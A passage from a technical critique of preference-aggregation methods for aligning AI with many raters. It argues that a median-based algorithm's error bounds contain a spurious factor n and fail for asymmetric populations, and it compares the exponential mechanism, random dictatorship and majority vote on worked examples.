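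The factor n appears to come from the proof rather than the algorithm. The proof replaces the raters' estimated weights with their true weights one rater at a time and adds up all n possible changes in the median. But if every number in a list changes by at most 0.1, the median also changes by at most 0.1, however long the list is. Applying this fact with a separate error bound for each feature removes the factor n. This requires each rater's comparisons to cover every feature well, and if they do so evenly, a factor of at most √d replaces n. Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound for raters with identical preferences still contains the factor n, which also suggests that the bound is too pessimistic.

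The part that is supposed to shrink with more raters has a more serious problem. It relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches their average as n grows, if extreme weights are rare enough. The lemma does not require the population to be symmetric, but in an asymmetric population the median and average can differ however many raters there are.

Suppose there is a single feature, which the policy can set anywhere from −1 to 1. In the population, 60% of raters give it a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of +4. No weight is extreme, so the lemma's condition holds. The average weight is

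$$0.6\times(-1)+0.4\times 4=1,$$

so the best policy sets the feature to 1 and has an average welfare of 1. But the median weight in a large sample is −1. With accurate estimates, the algorithm sets the feature to −1, and average welfare is −1. The loss is 2 per rater, and it doesn't shrink as n grows.

| Raters sampled | Chance that the median has the right sign |
|---|---|
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |
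| 1,001 | almost zero |

With few raters, chance sometimes gives the 40% a majority in the sample. A larger sample represents the population more accurately, so the wrong decision becomes nearly certain.

The lemma's proof fails for small distances. For the median to be at least t above the average, at least half of the raters must be that far above it. The proof assumes that each rater has a probability well below 1/2 of being this far above, which makes such an outcome very unlikely in a large sample. It makes the same assumption about distances below the average. But in the example, each rater has a 60% chance of being 2 below the average, so a majority of a large sample will probably be that far below. For an arbitrary population, the median is only guaranteed to lie within one standard deviation of the average.

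Kleine Buening and colleagues also use the lemma to derive that the algorithm's welfare fraction approaches 1 as n grows, given enough data, but in the example the fraction is −1. In their published abstract, they still say that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of raters and samples increase. The only condition they give there is suitable policy coverage, which would not exclude the population in the example.

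Symmetry would be sufficient but stricter than necessary. If a policy can set every feature independently between −1 and 1 and the estimates are accurate, the algorithm loses welfare only on features where the median and average weights have opposite signs. The loss per rater on each of those features is twice the absolute value of the average weight. A developer with estimated weights for a sample of raters could therefore check how often the signs differ before relying on the median, although strategic raters could distort the measured average.

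### Using intensity in a large pool

An approximately truthful rule can account for intensity and choose correctly in the same example if raters are honest. Suppose 1,000 raters report weights between −4 and 4, and the exponential mechanism sets the feature to either −1 or 1. With a privacy parameter of 0.05, no rater can gain more than about 5% of the largest possible difference in utility by lying. If everyone is honest, the mechanism chooses 1, the better setting, 99.8% of the time.

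A rater with a weight of −1 can still gain very slightly by reporting −4. If all 600 such raters do so, the average report falls from 1 to −0.8, and the mechanism chooses −1 about 99.3% of the time. With 10,000 raters, each would gain even less, but the mechanism would almost certainly choose correctly if everyone were honest and wrongly if the majority exaggerated.

### More raters on real data

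Adding raters does not improve random dictatorship's expected welfare for the population. If the raters are a random sample, the person drawn is a random member of the population whether the pool has ten people or 10,000. A larger pool only makes the result depend less on who was sampled.

Suppose 80% of a population prefers one response to another, and everyone cares equally. Random dictatorship chooses the majority's response 80% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. The share of raters who prefer that response typically differs from 80% by about nine percentage points in a sample of 20, and by less than one in a sample of 2,387, the number of people in the Community Alignment data. Sampling more people from the same population would make random dictatorship's welfare on that dataset less variable, but it would not remove the 26% loss, which comes from disagreement among the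 raters. The bound that Wojtowicz and colleagues derive from the spread of raters' weights doesn't shrink either, because the spread in a growing sample approaches the population's spread.

More raters can improve the result of a majority vote. In the 80–20 example, a single rater chooses the majority's response 80% of the time, a majority vote of 11 raters chooses it 98.8% of the time, and a vote of 101 almost always does. This increase brings welfare close to the optimum on queries where the majority prefers the option with higher average utility. Where a minority has more at stake, as in the example with weights of −1 and +4, choosing the majority's response more often moves welfare further from the optimum.
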